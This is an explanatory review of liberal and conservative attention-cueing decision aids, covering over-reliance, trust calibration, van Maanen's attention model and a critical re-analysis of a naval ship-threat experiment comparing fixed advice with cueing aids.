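# How liberal and conservative decision aids affect over-reliance and trust

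## What liberal and conservative aids are

A decision aid is a computer system that helps a person judge a situation but leaves the final choice to them. Many aids do this by drawing attention to things such as a contact on a radar screen, an entry in a patient's record, or a cyclist at the edge of the road. A liberal aid signals whatever it ranks as important, whether or not the user seems to be attending to it. A conservative aid signals something important only when it estimates that the user is not attending to it. The conservative policy appeals to designers who worry about over-reliance, which means following an aid when it is wrong, or failing to check because it gives no signal. They reason that users will keep doing the work themselves if the aid doesn't signal what they are already attending to.

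### Three aids on one screen

In the one experiment known to compare the liberal and conservative policies by name, an operator aboard a warship watches 24 ships on a screen and must keep the five most threatening ones marked. Four features count equally towards a ship's threat: high speed, a heading towards the warship, closeness, and a position outside the sea lanes. The ships speed up, turn and leave their lanes, so a correct set of marks soon goes out of date.

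Suppose the operator has marked ships 1 to 5. The aid adds up the four features for every ship and ranks ships 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 highest. Ship 8 comes next, and ships 4 and 5 are further down.

Under fixed advice, the aid always proposes a decision, whatever the user is doing. For example, it turns ships 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 white and fades the other nineteen to grey, so the user can finish the task by copying its choice.

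A liberal aid highlights the two weakest ships she has marked (4 and 5) and the three strongest she has not (6, 7 and 8). These are the ships where changing her mind is most likely to help. If she agrees with the ranking, she will unmark 4 and 5, mark 6 and 7, and leave 8 unmarked, but she has to work that out herself. The aid would highlight five ships even if her marks were perfect, because it always picks the weakest marked ships and the strongest unmarked ones, so a highlight is not evidence of a mistake.

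A conservative aid highlights only those of the same five ships that she doesn't already seem to be watching. If her gaze and mouse clicks suggest that she has just been studying ships 4, 5 and 6, only 7 and 8 light up. If she seems to be attending to all five, nothing lights up.

Both aids need a prescriptive attention model, which estimates where the user's attention should be. The conservative aid also needs a descriptive attention model, which estimates where the user's attention is. The liberal aid in this example changes its highlights in response to the operator's marks, but not to where she is looking.

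### Timing, content and evidence

The three aids differ in when they signal and in what the signal contains, and these two differences are easy to confuse. Fixed advice contains a decision, while the liberal and conservative aids give only a cue, which directs the operator's attention without recommending a decision. Both can appear on the screen as a white ship among grey ones, and they differ in what the operator has learned the white ship means. If she treats the liberal aid's cues as recommendations, she will wrongly mark ship 8.

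Fixed advice and the liberal aid are alike in timing because neither waits for signs of inattention. An experiment that compares fixed advice with a conservative aid therefore changes both timing and content, and any difference in over-reliance could come from either. Isolating the effect of timing requires comparing a liberal and a conservative aid that give the same cues.

Designers also choose how much evidence about the world an aid needs before it signals. The terms can be confusing here because signal detection theory, the mathematical account of how a person or device tells signals from noise, already uses "liberal" and "conservative" for this choice. Suppose an alarm has to find the five threats among the 24 ships from noisy data. With a low threshold, weak evidence sets it off, so it might flag all five threats and six harmless ships. With a high threshold, it might flag only three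 of the threats, avoiding the false alarms but missing two threats. Signal detection theory calls the low threshold liberal and the high one conservative.

An alarm's threshold is the amount of evidence of danger it needs, regardless of where the operator is looking. A high-threshold alarm stays off when that evidence is weak. An aid that is conservative about attention can stay off even for a clearly dangerous ship, if the operator appears to have seen it. A designer could also combine a low evidence threshold with signals that appear only when the operator seems inattentive. The naval experiment's definition of conservativeness, the inverse of a system's tendency to provide support, covers both senses. Here, "liberal aid" and "conservative aid" always refer to attention, and "low threshold" and "high threshold" describe alarms.

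### Relying too much, too little, and on silence

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can result in a failure to monitor or a biased decision. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say often results from false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

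*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, describes real cases of misuse and disuse. In its example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In its example of disuse, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

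On the naval screen, over-reliance can take two forms. The aid may overrate a harmless ship, and the operator marks it because it is white. Or the aid may underrate a dangerous ship, and the operator never examines it because it is grey. Recent research on AI advice often defines over-reliance only as accepting wrong advice, which suits systems that always give an answer. For an aid that often gives no signal, the definition must also cover cases where the operator misses something because the aid did not flag it. Under-reliance is ignoring an aid when it is right. For example, the aid highlights ship 7, which is among the five most dangerous, but the operator dismisses the highlight as another glitch.

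The operator's response to a signal can vary independently of her response to the absence of one. Meyer named these responses compliance and reliance in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the aid signals, as when she turns to ship 7 because it has lit up. Reliance is taking no action, or not checking, because the aid has not signalled, as when she leaves ship 15 unexamined because it is grey. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer label.

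Neither response is a fault in itself, and how far each is justified depends on a different number. The low-threshold alarm described above flagged eleven ships, of which five were threats, so a flag was right 45% of the time. All thirteen ships that it left unflagged were harmless. The high-threshold alarm was right in all three of its flags, but two of the 21 ships it passed over were dangerous. Statisticians call the share of correct signals the positive predictive value and the share of correct silences the negative predictive value:

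- Positive predictive value = threats flagged ÷ all ships flagged (5/11 for the low threshold, 3/3 for the high one).
- Negative predictive value = harmless ships not flagged ÷ all ships not flagged (13/13 for the low threshold, 19/21 for the high one).

An operator who knew these figures would comply readily with the high-threshold alarm and rely more on the low-threshold alarm when it is silent. The experiments on alarm thresholds test whether real operators separate the two responses this clearly.

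A grey ship is also harder to interpret under a conservative aid. When a liberal aid leaves a ship grey, the operator can infer that the ranking gives no special reason to reconsider it. Under a conservative aid, a grey ship may be unimportant, or it may be important and the aid has estimated that she is already watching it, and the screen looks the same in both cases. If the aid's estimate is wrong, she can miss a ship that it had ranked correctly.

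Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Suppose the aid gets one ship in five wrong, and after several quiet minutes the operator stops inspecting grey ships altogether. She is complacent from that moment, even if no grey ship happens to be dangerous. If she never acts on a wrong signal, which is over-reliance in the narrower sense, her final score will not reveal the complacency. Operators also differ in competence, which here means how well they perform the task without the aid, for instance how accurately they pick the five threats when nothing on the screen is highlighted.

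### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, so asking operators how much they trust an aid does not measure how much they rely on it. They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They link trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs about the automation feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust the aid but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it anyway because she is too busy or trusts her own eye even less. Reliance also comes in degrees, since she can follow three highlights and ignore two.

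Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a user believes an aid to be and how reliable it is. If an aid's rankings are right 60% of the time, an operator who believes they are right 90% of the time overtrusts it, and one who believes 30% distrusts it. These percentages measure the belief underlying trust, which is easier to ask about than trust itself. Lee and See add two properties that an average can hide. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator whose estimate moves only from 58% to 62% while the aid goes from poor to excellent has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. If the aid's errors are in ranking slow ships, an operator with high specificity would doubt those rankings but trust the rankings of fast ships. She would also notice when a reliable period ends.

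They also divide the bases of trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). The distinction matters because an operator can judge a liberal aid largely by comparing its highlights with the ships, but to understand why a conservative aid highlighted nothing, she would have to know something about its estimate of her attention.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between trust and reliance. In the study, 298 people used 15 student records to predict who would graduate and who would drop out, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right in 11 cases, and then reported their trust in a questionnaire. The correlation between reported trust and the share of suggestions people accepted was 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in acceptance. Participants who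 knew little about the subject reported less trust than the others, but their reliance on the AI did not differ. The stakes were imaginary and the link may be stronger in real work, but a questionnaire that correlates this weakly with behaviour cannot replace a record of what people do.

Behaviour is also difficult to measure. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that over-reliance is an action, not a feeling, and describe three common measures. The agreement rate is how often the user's final answer matches the aid's. It doesn't distinguish users who followed the aid from those who reached the same answer alone. The switch fraction avoids this problem by recording users' answers before they see the advice, then counting how often they change them to match it. Weight of advice measures how far users move towards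 the advice on a continuous scale. For example, an operator who rates a ship's threat at 40, sees the aid's rating of 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway.

Even an accurate measure of reliance does not show whether the reliance was appropriate. An operator who follows every suggestion from an aid that is right nine times in ten will score well without ever distinguishing good suggestions from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make this objection to much of the literature. Their review includes only the 22 studies that met their requirement for objective measures of appropriate reliance, and excludes those that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. They adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Experimenters therefore have to look at cases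 where the aid is wrong to detect over-reliance.

Reliance on cues is hard to measure. If the aid highlights a ship and the operator inspects it but leaves it unmarked, she has complied with the cue. Agreement and switching have no obvious meaning in this case because the aid made no recommendation for her to accept or reject. A good test comparing liberal and conservative aids would record which ships she inspects, both highlighted and unhighlighted, and how often she misses a threat that the aid failed to signal.

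### What each kind of evidence can show

Direct evidence requires an experiment in which the same people do the same task with the same cues and only the timing changes. The naval experiment comes closest, but because it is a single study, any conclusion depends heavily on how well its conservative aid estimated attention and on what the experimenters measured.

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine according to the person's state. Laboratory studies of it can show whether help triggered by high workload or falling performance works better than constant help, which is relevant to the timing of aids. But an operator who gets a cue still has to do the task, unlike one whose whole task is taken over by a machine, so the effects on over-reliance may not be the same.

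Experiments on alarm thresholds vary how much evidence an aid requires before it signals. They can show how false alarms and misses change users' compliance with alarms and reliance on silence, which matters for any aid that signals more or less often. Because the aids in these experiments do not take the user's attention into account, the results cannot show what happens when an aid withholds a signal because the user seems to have noticed already.

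Studies of warnings in cars and hospitals can show whether an effect holds outside the laboratory, among people with other things to do. But two real systems may differ in timing, content and threshold at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Studies comparing constant AI advice with advice given only when needed can vary timing alone, but the advice is usually a proposed answer. "Needed" may also mean that the user is likely to be wrong, and that estimate of competence can miss a highly competent operator who is looking at the wrong ship.

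## How an aid decides that the user is not attending, and what theory predicts

An aid cannot observe attention directly, so a conservative aid has to infer it from what the user does and what is on her screen. The case for such an aid therefore depends on how good that inference is. Van Maanen's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams* (2010), describes one way of making it in enough detail to follow by hand. The dissertation collects papers by van Maanen and several colleagues, including the one on the naval experiment.

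### Estimating where the user is attending

The descriptive attention model in the dissertation's published code divides the screen into a grid of ten cells by ten. Twice a second it updates an attention value for every cell, in four steps:

1. It gives each cell a task factor, which is high if the cell contains a ship worth watching. The factor is a weighted average of the ship's features, such as speed and distance. If several ships share a cell, the highest average counts, and an empty cell gets a default value.
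2. It gives each cell a gaze factor, which is 1 at the point where the eye tracker finds the user looking and falls with distance from there.
3. It multiplies the two factors and divides each product by the sum over all cells. The values then add up to 1, which stands for the limit on how much a person can attend to at once.
4. It blends these values with the previous estimate, because gaze jumps about more than attention does. A reader's eyes land on a few letters at a time while she takes in a whole phrase.

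The blend works like this:

attention now = 0.894 × previous estimate + 0.106 × new value

The weights come from a decay setting of 0.8 per second, which is √0.8, or 0.894, over half a second. After t seconds, old information has a weight of 0.8ᵗ, so its weight halves about every 3.1 seconds.

An example with invented numbers shows how the aid's estimate of attention can lag behind the operator's gaze. Cell A holds a fast ship with a task factor of 8, and cells B and C hold slower ships with a factor of 4 each. The operator is looking at B, so the gaze factors are 0.25 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Multiplying the two factors gives 2, 4 and 2, and dividing by the total gives shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If A's previous estimate was 0.60 because she had just been studying it, its new estimate is 0.56. After she has looked at B for three seconds, A's estimate is still 0.43. An aid that counts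 anything above 0.4 as attended will stay silent if the ship in A turns towards her during that time.

The task factor gives a dangerous ship a higher attention value than a harmless one at the same distance from the user's gaze, because danger counts as evidence that she is watching. The aid is therefore slower to register inattention to dangerous ships. If the eye tracker loses her eyes, the code gives every cell the same gaze factor, and the new values depend only on the task. The aid then treats her as watching whatever is important, even if she has left the room.

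Another setting controls how steeply the gaze factor falls with distance from the cell the user is looking at. The published code uses a weight of 1 and measures distance as a fraction of the screen's diagonal, so even a cell in the opposite corner keeps at least half the gaze factor of the cell she is looking at. An earlier version squared the distance, counted in cells, and used a weight of 0.3, so a cell five cells away kept only 12%. The two versions could easily give different answers about whether she is watching a ship near the edge.

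### Comparing attention paid with attention required

On the naval screen, the prescriptive model is the ranking of ships by threat. Van Maanen and colleagues combined it with the descriptive model in a software component, the Human Attention-Based Task Allocator (HABTA). HABTA compares estimated with required attention and intervenes when they differ by more than a threshold. It can either draw the operator's attention to what she has neglected, as a conservative aid does, or take over that part of the task.

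Neef, van Maanen and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Work-Centered and Human-Aware Support Agents for Augmented Cognition in Tactical Environments*, give the rule in pseudo-code. A program observes both the operator and a software agent that is monitoring the same area. If the difference between the operator and the agent exceeds a threshold, the program informs the operator and assigns contacts to the agent.

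Every object on the screen falls into one of four cases:

| | Attention required | Attention not required |
|---|---|---|
| Attention paid | Hit: a conservative aid stays silent | False alarm: the user spends attention on something unimportant |
| Attention not paid | Miss: a conservative aid signals | Correct rejection: a conservative aid stays silent |

Here, "miss" and "false alarm" refer to the user's errors, whereas in work on alarms they refer to the device's. Misses often result from overconfidence. According to van Maanen, inexperienced operators pay too little attention to ships they have already classed as neutral, and may not notice when one starts to behave like an enemy. False alarms happen when a harmless ship does something eye-catching. A conservative aid does not signal false alarms, although the attention a user wastes on them may make her miss something elsewhere.

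The program counted a location as attended if its attention value exceeded 0.03, three times what each of 100 cells would get if attention were spread evenly. In one recorded run, after 37 seconds, the participant was paying no attention to one region, and the region needed none. Two seconds later it did need attention, so the program made the contacts there more conspicuous. By 43 seconds the participant's gaze had moved to the region, and the program stopped highlighting it.

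The dissertation also uses the four cases to grade a user's overall attention. One chapter defines sensitivity, written d′, as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and suggests that an aid might step in when d′ is low. The standard definition in signal detection theory, which a later chapter uses, converts each rate to a z-score (a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations) before subtracting. A user with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 89% has the same plain difference, 0.10, as a user with rates of 55% and 45%, but the standard d′ is 1.10 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A threshold chosen for one measure therefore can't be applied to the other.

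### How well the attention model works

To check the model, van Maanen and colleagues froze the task at random moments and asked people to click on the ships they had attended to in the previous three seconds. The pilot had one participant. At one freeze, the participant and the model each picked eight of the 27 ships, and six of their picks matched.

The model counted two ships as attended that the participant had not picked. If either had been important, a conservative aid would have failed to signal it. The model also left out two ships that the participant had picked, which could have caused needless signals.

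A larger test with 42 students compared three versions of the model, which used only gaze, only knowledge of the task, or both. The students had to watch a temperature gauge at the same time. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen attended ship a higher value than a randomly chosen unattended one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

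| Version | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Gaze only | 0.58 |
| Task only | 0.62 |
| Combined | 0.66 |

The combined version was significantly better than the other two. The researchers had expected the models to do better in simple scenarios than in complex ones. They had also expected the versions that use task knowledge to do better with good performers than with poor ones. They found no significant difference in either case, and concluded that it was too early to say whether the combined model was reliable enough for support systems.

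A score of 0.66 is low for this purpose. The task-only version also scored higher than the gaze-only version, which suggests that much of the combined model's accuracy comes from assuming that people watch what they should. A conservative aid is useful only when that assumption is false. The benchmark is also imperfect, because people may not remember, or may never have known, what they were attending to.

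Fitting the model to each person may help. In a different game, van Maanen and a colleague tuned seven settings, including the decay and the weight given to gaze, separately for each of five participants. The tuned models scored higher than the untuned one, though with so few people the result only just reached significance (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test).

Another trial tested the whole loop, with highlighting on for ten minutes and off for ten minutes. Performance averaged 0.871 with highlighting and 0.854 without, where 1 is perfect. The trial appears to have had a single participant, and the statistical test treated more than 5,000 moments from that person's session as separate observations. The very small p-value is therefore not evidence that other people would benefit, and according to the dissertation, the order of the two periods might explain the gain.

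The eye movements in that trial are more informative. When the program found a neglected location, the participant's gaze moved closer to it within three seconds in 88% of cases with highlighting and in about 80% without. By the dissertation's geometric estimate, an arbitrary eye movement would bring the gaze no further from the target about 72% to 80% of the time. Highlighting attracted the eyes, but most of the movement towards neglected locations would have happened without it.

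### When a signal is worth sending

Van Maanen treats the threshold for signalling as a setting to be chosen. Elementary decision theory shows what the choice should depend on. Let p be the probability that the user is not attending to an important event, given everything the aid has observed. Let C be the cost of interrupting her, which is the whole effect of a needless signal. Let L be the loss that a signal prevents if she would otherwise have missed the event. Signalling always costs C and prevents L with probability p, so it is worthwhile if pL is greater than C:

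signal if p > C ÷ L

If missing an event is 20 times as bad as a needless signal, the aid should signal whenever the chance of inattention is above 5%. L is the loss that a signal prevents, which may be much less than the loss from a missed event. If the user ignores half of all signals, or half of them come too late, L is halved and the aid should require stronger evidence of inattention.

A liberal aid signals every important event without estimating p. That is the right policy if p exceeds C ÷ L even when the user seems to be looking.

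The following illustration uses invented figures. There are 100 important events, and the aid ranks all of them correctly. The conservative aid's inattention detector catches 80% of the user's lapses and wrongly fires on 10% of the events she is attending to. A user who attends to 80 events has 20 lapses. The liberal aid gives her 100 signals, of which she needs 20. The conservative aid gives her 24, of which she needs 16, and it misses the other 4 lapses. The same arithmetic for a less attentive and a more attentive user gives these averages:

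| Events attended to | Liberal signals (needed) | Conservative signals (needed) | Lapses the conservative aid misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 (50) | 45 (40) | 10 |
| 80 | 100 (20) | 24 (16) | 4 |
| 95 | 100 (5) | 13.5 (4) | 1 |

For the user who attends to 80 events, switching from the conservative aid to the liberal one adds 76 signals and catches 4 more lapses. The switch is worthwhile if an uncaught lapse does more than 19 times as much harm as an interruption. That threshold falls to 5.5 times for the user who attends to only 50 events and rises to 86.5 times for the user who attends to 95. The conservative aid therefore suits attentive users whose mistakes do moderate harm. On a warship, where missing one attack could kill many people, the liberal aid would be the better choice by this comparison, unless needless signals did more than briefly distract the crew, for instance by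 leading them to ignore the aid.

The table also shows that even a conservative aid's signals are mostly needless for the most attentive user (about 70%), because she has so few lapses to catch.

The detector in this illustration is also much better than the model that van Maanen tested. Suppose that the attention values for attended and unattended ships follow two normal curves of equal spread. With an area under the curve of 0.66, a detector that wrongly fires on 10% of attended events would catch only about 24% of lapses. To catch 80% of lapses, it would have to fire on about 60% of attended events. The user who attends to 80 events would then get 64 signals, 48 of them needless, and the aid would still miss 4 lapses. This conversion is rough because the measured score covers all the ships on the screen, while an aid has to judge attention only to the important ones. That may well be harder,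 because the task factor is high for all the important ships and so does little to tell them apart.

### What silence can mean

A conservative aid's silence is ambiguous. Suppose that the 100 important events are mixed with 900 unimportant ones. A liberal aid that ranks events correctly is silent only about the 900. With the user who attends to 80 important events, the conservative aid of the first illustration is silent about 976: the 900 unimportant events, 72 important events that she is already attending to, and 4 lapses that the detector missed.

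She can separate some of these cases herself. If she knows she is studying ship 9, the aid's silence about it is no evidence that the ship is harmless. If she knows she hasn't looked at ship 15, silence means either that the ship is unimportant or that the detector has failed. But she has to know what she has been attending to, and she needs the aid because people lose track of that.

Relying on the aid's silence would be safe in 972 of the 976 cases, so a user who does it has little reason to stop. She will notice most of the 8 needless signals, because they point to ships she was already watching, but she will not notice the 4 missed lapses unless something goes wrong later. Her experience may therefore suggest that the aid signals too often, when its more serious fault is missing lapses. This makes her trust in the aid's silence hard to calibrate, because the errors that should lower it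 are the hardest for her to observe.

### The argument that conservative aids reduce over-reliance

Van Maanen and colleagues assumed that people over-rely on an aid when following it is easier than doing the task. They reasoned that users would copy fixed advice, including its errors, because copying is easy. With a cue, the user still has to interpret the ship's behaviour and decide, and she may notice a bad cue while doing so. This is a good reason to prefer cues to fixed advice, but it applies equally to liberal and conservative aids.

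The argument for the conservative policy in particular depends on the assumption that when an aid highlights ships affects how much of the screen the user monitors. If the aid always highlights whatever is important, the user can work through the highlights and ignore everything else. She has to keep track of some ships herself when the aid leaves out those she is already watching, because the highlights are then no longer a complete list of the important ones.

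However, the missing ships are the ones she is already looking at. She can keep watching those, add whatever lights up, and never search the screen herself. A conservative aid may even reward inattention, since looking at an important ship removes its highlight and looking away brings it back. In the illustration, a user who stopped attending to anything would get 80 signals for the 100 important events, so for her the conservative aid would work like a liberal aid with a fifth of the signals missing. The theory cannot predict whether users learn to rely on the aid in this way.

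A further premise is that users who stay involved in the task catch more of the automation's errors. Parasuraman and Riley proposed shifting tasks between people and machines partly for this reason. The premise is plausible, but a conservative aid measures involvement mainly by gaze, which does not reliably show attention or comprehension. People can attend to something without looking directly at it. They can also look at something without taking it in, as when an operator studies a ship for ten seconds and misjudges its heading.

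In an early paper on the attention model, van Maanen and colleagues explicitly assume that a user who is attending to an object will deal with it correctly. They argue that this is reasonable because the system is for highly trained users, who are unlikely to make mistakes once they are aware of the situation. The assumption is much weaker for novices. A conservative aid does nothing while a novice looks at a dangerous ship and decides that it is harmless. The liberal aid on the naval screen would keep highlighting that ship if it was among the three strongest she had left unmarked, which gives her a reason to look again.

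Supporters can also argue that rarer signals deserve more weight. In the illustration, the user who attends to 80 events needs 67% of the conservative aid's signals but only 20% of the liberal aid's, so she has better reason to respond quickly to each signal from the conservative aid. But a habit of responding quickly will also lead her to do so when the aid has ranked a harmless ship too high.

The conservative policy has the disadvantage of being less predictable. Under the liberal aid, highlights change when the ships move or the user changes her marks, both of which she can see. The conservative aid can also add or remove a highlight because its estimate of her attention, which she cannot see, has crossed a threshold. Neef and colleagues were concerned about such "automation surprises", in which a system does something its operator did not expect. They proposed that operators create and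 configure their own support agents, with an explicit agreement about when an agent may interrupt or act alone. An operator who had set the rules herself should find the results easier to anticipate. However, Neef and colleagues designed an experiment but reported no results, and configuring an aid takes time that a busy operator may not have.

Van Maanen and colleagues based their predictions for the naval experiment on their side of the argument, but the experiment confirmed very little of what they predicted. They expected both kinds of cue to produce better performance, more trust and a stronger feeling of responsibility than fixed advice, but to be harder to understand. They expected all these effects to be stronger with the conservative aid than with the liberal one, and stronger for competent users, whose actions would agree more closely with the aid's model of the task.

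Even if a conservative aid reduces over-reliance by keeping people more attentive, they may not miss fewer events. Suppose that a user attends to only 50% of events on her own with a liberal aid, because she has become complacent, but to 80% with a conservative one. She acts on every signal she gets. The aid correctly ranks 100 important events but wrongly ranks another 10 as unimportant, so neither policy signals those 10. With the liberal aid, she misses 5 events, all from those 10. With the conservative aid, she misses 6, which are 2 of those 10 and 4 correctly ranked events where the detector fails to catch her lapse in attention. She would miss fewer events with the conservative aid only if the ranking overlooked more than about 13 important events.

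## The experiment that compared the two policies directly

Van Maanen, Lucassen and van Dongen tested these predictions in the naval experiment reported in *Adaptive Attention Allocation Support* (2011). Participants performed about equally well with the liberal and conservative aids, and better with fixed advice than with either. The researchers still concluded that both kinds of cue must have eliminated inappropriate reliance, although they report no measure of it.

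### What the participants did

The participants were 40 paid college students with an average age of 24. They studied examples of the four threat criteria, passed a test on paper and practised for five minutes under supervision. Each then did four ten-minute trials, one without an aid and one with each of the three aids. The researchers balanced the order of the trials across participants so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one aid. Before each trial they explained how to use the aid, and afterwards the participant filled in a questionnaire. Errors during the sessions spoiled the data of two participants, leaving 38.

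All three aids used the same ranking of the 24 ships. Fixed advice always highlighted the top five, and the liberal aid always highlighted the participant's two weakest marked ships and three strongest unmarked ones. The conservative aid highlighted only those of the liberal aid's five ships whose estimated attention value was below a preset threshold, which could be anywhere from none to all five.

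Van Maanen and colleagues call both cueing aids "adaptive" because both respond to what the participant does. Their first four hypotheses compare adaptive aids with fixed advice, and only the fifth compares the liberal policy with the conservative one.

### Errors and scoring

With a perfect ranking, a participant could have scored full marks by copying the fixed advice, so the researchers added errors. They swapped the threat values of one to four of the five most threatening ships with those of ships ranked just below, down to tenth place. The share of wrong ships in the top five changed every two minutes. In one version of the schedule it was 20%, then 80%, 50%, 80% and 20%. The other two versions used the same five values in a different order, so the top five was half wrong on average in every trial. The researchers do not explain how 50% of five ships could be wrong. All three aids had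 the same errors in their rankings.

The score took account of how serious each mistake was. Let t₅ and t₆ be the threat values of the ships that truly rank fifth and sixth, and let m be the midpoint between them. A ship that the participant has classified wrongly then costs her

penalty for ship x = |tₓ − m| ÷ (the sum of |tₖ − m| over all 24 ships)

Her score, shown below as a percentage, is 1 minus the sum of her penalties. The formula includes only ships that are "incorrectly selected", but the researchers write that missed threats also lowered the score, so the examples here count both.

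Suppose consecutive threat values are one unit apart. The fifth and sixth ships are then half a unit from the midpoint, the first and tenth are 4.5 units from it, and the distances of all 24 ships add up to 193. The table gives the penalty for each of three mistakes.

| Mistake | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Marking the 6th ship instead of the 5th | 0.5 |
| Marking the 10th ship instead of the 1st | 4.7 |
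| Marking the 24th ship instead of the 5th | 9.8 |

A participant who marked five ships at random would average about 75 points on this scale, so a two-point difference is larger than it looks.

### Why half-wrong advice could still help

The researchers swapped threats only with ships of nearby rank, so copying an error in the fixed advice lowered a participant's score only slightly. With evenly spaced threats and random swaps, each copied error lowers the score by 2.6 points on average. The advice contained 2.5 errors on average, so a participant who copied it at every moment would lose 6.5 points and score 93.5.

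That is higher than the average score in any condition of the experiment. The result does not depend much on the even spacing, since the copier would score about 91.5 if the threat values followed a bell curve instead. Even while four of the five suggestions were wrong, she would score about 90 with even spacing or 86 with the bell curve, compared with an average of 87.6 for participants without an aid. A real copier would score somewhat lower because she needs time to click, and the actual threat values may have been distributed differently.

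If the figures are roughly right, copying the aid's advice was a good strategy over a whole trial. The errors were meant to make copying a poor strategy, and the argument for cues assumes that people who copy advice do worse as a result. Participants using fixed advice averaged 89.2, so some of them might have scored higher by relying on it more. The result could have been different if the errors had been rarer but more serious, such as the aid ranking an attacking ship last.

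### What happened to performance

The average scores were close together:

| | No aid | Fixed advice | Liberal aid | Conservative aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 87.62 | 89.24 | 87.34 | 87.16 |
| Standard deviation | 3.27 | 2.20 | 1.73 | 1.87 |

The differences between the three aids were significant overall (F(2,72) = 27.40, p < .001). In the follow-up comparisons, participants did significantly better with fixed advice than with either cueing aid (p < .001 for both), and the two cueing aids did not differ (p = 1). The six hypotheses fared as follows:

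| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Participants perform better with cues than with fixed advice | They performed significantly worse |
| 2. They trust cues more | No significant difference |
| 3. They find cues harder to understand | No significant difference |
| 4. They feel more responsible for the outcome with cues | No significant difference |
| 5. These effects are stronger with the conservative aid than with the liberal one | No significant difference on any measure |
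| 6. These effects are stronger for good performers | Supported only for trust in the conservative aid |

Participants also did better with fixed advice than with no aid. Van Maanen and colleagues report this as t(74) = 2.53, p < .001, but those figures give a p-value of about .013. They also used a test meant for two separate groups, although the same 38 people did both trials. A paired test, which compares each person's two results, would probably have given stronger evidence, since people who do well in one trial tend to do well in the next. If the correlation between the two trials was 0.5, for example, a paired test would give a p-value of about .001. The conclusion is probably right, but the reported test supports it less strongly than the paper implies.

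The researchers did not report a test of the cueing aids against no aid. Participants scored slightly lower with the aids than without them, by 0.28 points with the liberal aid and 0.46 with the conservative one. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance under any plausible assumption about how consistent people were from trial to trial. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the cues improved average performance.

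The standard deviation of scores was almost twice as large without an aid as with the liberal aid, although the averages were nearly the same. The cues may have helped weak performers and held back strong ones. A score one standard deviation below average was 84.4 without an aid and 85.6 with the liberal aid, while a score one standard deviation above average was 90.9 without an aid and 89.1 with the liberal aid. But the people with low or high scores need not be the same in both conditions, and performance may simply have been more erratic without an aid.

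The researchers tested whether competence changed the aids' effect on performance and found no significant interaction (F(2,72) = 0.22, p = .80). The test compared only the three aids with one another, because the researchers had already used the unaided trial to divide participants into good and poor performers and could not fairly reuse it as an outcome. A separate unaided trial, used only to measure competence, would have let them check whether cues narrow the gap between good and poor performers.

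### Fixed advice differs in more than timing

The largest difference in the experiment, about two points, was between fixed advice and the cues. We can learn little about the liberal and conservative policies from this difference, because fixed advice proposed an answer and the cues did not.

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had already studied this difference in content on its own. They compared status information, which describes the situation, with recommendations, which propose what to do about it. Their participants identified aircraft in an air-defence task. According to van Maanen and colleagues, Crocoll and Coury found that automating the analysis and the decision made identification faster as long as the automation was reliable. When it was unreliable, errors did more harm if the automation made decisions than if it only gathered information.

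*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) found a similar pattern among pilots. Three groups of nine pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had a status display, one had a command display that told them how to respond, and one had neither. Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, both groups with displays did worse than the group without one, especially the group with the command display.

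These results gave van Maanen and colleagues good reason to expect that an unreliable aid would do less harm by giving cues than by giving answers. But in their own experiment, participants scored highest when the aid gave answers and half of those answers were wrong. This could be because errors had less serious consequences in their experiment. A student who marked the seventh most threatening ship instead of the fourth lost about a point and a half, whereas a pilot who follows a wrong instruction in icing conditions can make a dangerous situation worse.

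*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI support for pilots, cites research that attributes inappropriate reliance partly to systems that recommend a complete answer and ignore the rest of the decision process. This supports changing what an aid tells its user, but gives no reason to withhold a cue when the user seems to be paying attention.

Van Maanen and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results with cues. The first is that cues made the task more complex, which left participants less mental capacity for watching ships. With fixed advice, participants could simply mark the white ships, but with the liberal aid they had to work out which white ships they had already marked, compare them with the others and decide whether to change anything. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure mental workload, and participants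 rated the cueing aids as no harder to understand than fixed advice.

The paper's second explanation is that the participants were novices who learned at different rates, which would make their scores more variable than those of experts. Extra variation could hide a real benefit of cues, but it does not explain a highly significant result in the opposite direction, especially when each participant used all three aids. Inexperience could still matter in another way, because the usefulness of a cue depends on the judgement of the person acting on it, and students with five minutes of practice may not have known what to do with a highlighted ship.
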